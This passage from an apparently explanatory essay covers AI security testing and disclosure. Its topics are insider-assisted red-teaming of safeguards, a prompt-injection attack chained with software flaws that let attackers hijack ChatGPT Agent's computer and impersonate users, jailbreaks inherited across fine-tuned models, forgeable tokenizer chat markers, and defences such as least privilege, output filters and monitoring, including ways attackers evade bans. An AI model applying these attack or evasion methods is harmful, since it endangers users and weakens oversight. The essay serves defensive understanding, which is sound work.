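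Anthropic and OpenAI both credit the inside information with making the testers more effective. Anthropic says it helped them focus on promising areas instead of searching blindly. OpenAI believes the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found some failures that malicious users without the same access and expertise would have had much more trouble finding. UK AISI confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the non-public tools and details helped its evaluations.

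But neither company describes a second team that attacked the same safeguards without the information, so we can't tell from these accounts how many of the weaknesses an outsider would have found. It is plausible that the information helped, because Checkpoint-GCG did far better against SecAlign than ordinary GCG by starting from the undefended model. Anthropic's testers could similarly develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger safeguards.

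Early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, helped a CAISI team understand the system's architecture. The team later found two software vulnerabilities in the released version, but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless. It then combined them with a prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI reporting it.

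The public knows about these findings mainly from the companies that the testers examined. NIST (2025), which hosts CAISI, mentioned the work on 25 September and referred readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI's later statement, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, sets out what outside assessments should disclose, including the system tested, the methods and the resources available. If assessment reports also listed what the testers knew about the safeguards, readers could judge how far a result applies to an attacker who knew less.

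### One base under many products

Secrecy about the base model also means that the people who most need to hear about a weakness may not know they have it. Bommasani and colleagues warned in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that products adapted from the same model all inherit its defects.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, many jailbreak prompts that worked on a base model also worked on its fine-tuned versions, but others didn't. A single weakness can therefore affect many products built on the same base model without affecting all of them.

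Faults in the files that come with a base model may spread more reliably, because deployers who reuse the files also keep the faults. For example, Yang, Jang and Lim found forgeable chat markers in most of the Qwen family's tokenizers. Nobody can easily count the commercial products that share these files, because many deployers don't name their base model.

Suppose the bicycle shop buys a finished assistant from a vendor who won't say what it is built on. Researchers then announce a serious weakness in a popular base model. The shop can't tell whether the warning applies to its assistant, so it doesn't know whether to switch off refunds while it waits for a fix. Users of Cursor's Composer 2 were in a similar position. They had no way to know that a warning about Kimi K2.5 could apply to them until a developer read the program's network traffic and found that Composer 2 was built on that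 model.

The shop could try fingerprinting its own assistant, but the methods are sometimes wrong, especially on models with a lot of additional training. Errors matter less to criminals, who can try an attack on a hundred shops and profit from the few where it works. Measures that hide a model's fingerprint also make fingerprinting harder for the shop.

A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the developer privately and delays publication to allow time for a fix. Hall and colleagues note that with AI it is often unclear whom to tell. The developer of a freely downloadable model may not know which companies use it. A vendor could solve part of the problem by privately telling its business customers which base model it uses and asking them to keep it confidential.

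### What developers must publish

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The public is entitled to much less, mainly a summary of the content used for training. Providers are exempt from both documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and details of their architecture and use, unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

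The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. For models with systemic risk, its signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk reports where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires more from developers of the models trained with the most computing power. When they release a new one, they must publish a report that covers, among other things, its intended uses, supported languages and kinds of output. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments.

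A developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so a reader can usually see that something is missing. It must also keep the full text for five years.

Some of the required facts could help an attacker. For example, an attacker could use a list of supported languages to guess where refusal training may be thin. But anyone can learn which languages a model supports by trying them, so hiding the list would inconvenience customers more than attackers. These duties fall on model developers and don't require the bicycle shop to tell its customers which base model it uses.

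### Protections that don't depend on secrecy

Saltzer and Schroeder's list of principles also includes *least privilege*, which means giving every program and user only the access they need. A planted instruction that needs a tool the shop's assistant doesn't have will fail even if the attacker has read the whole system prompt.

In 83% of cases on the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent restricted to the tools that the user's task required would have lacked a tool the attacker needed. The restriction has to be in place before the agent reads any text from strangers, or the text could influence which tools it gets. It can't stop an attacker from misusing a permitted tool, for example by getting the agent to refund the wrong customer. A limit on refund size, enforced by ordinary software, would at least cap the loss.

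A check outside the model can protect a known piece of text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested ways of stopping a model from revealing a secret to an attacker who adapted to each defence. Most defences looked strong for the first 25 rounds, but every one that relied on the model failed in longer tests. Filtering the attacker's input also failed. The only defence that never leaked the secret was a fixed program that searched each answer for it before the user saw the answer. The paper promotes the services of a company, Swept AI, so an independent test would be useful. Such a program also has to be given the text to search for, so it could guard a password but couldn't recognise a misleading summary of a lock's reviews.

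Monitoring can catch attackers while they are still experimenting. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole moderation system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have flagged a real attacker and led to a ban. The testing did not confirm this, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. A determined attacker might also try to avoid a ban by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

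The bicycle shop could watch for the same pattern, such as dozens of slightly different versions of a blocked request from one customer, but it wouldn't see an attacker practicing on a downloaded copy of the base model.
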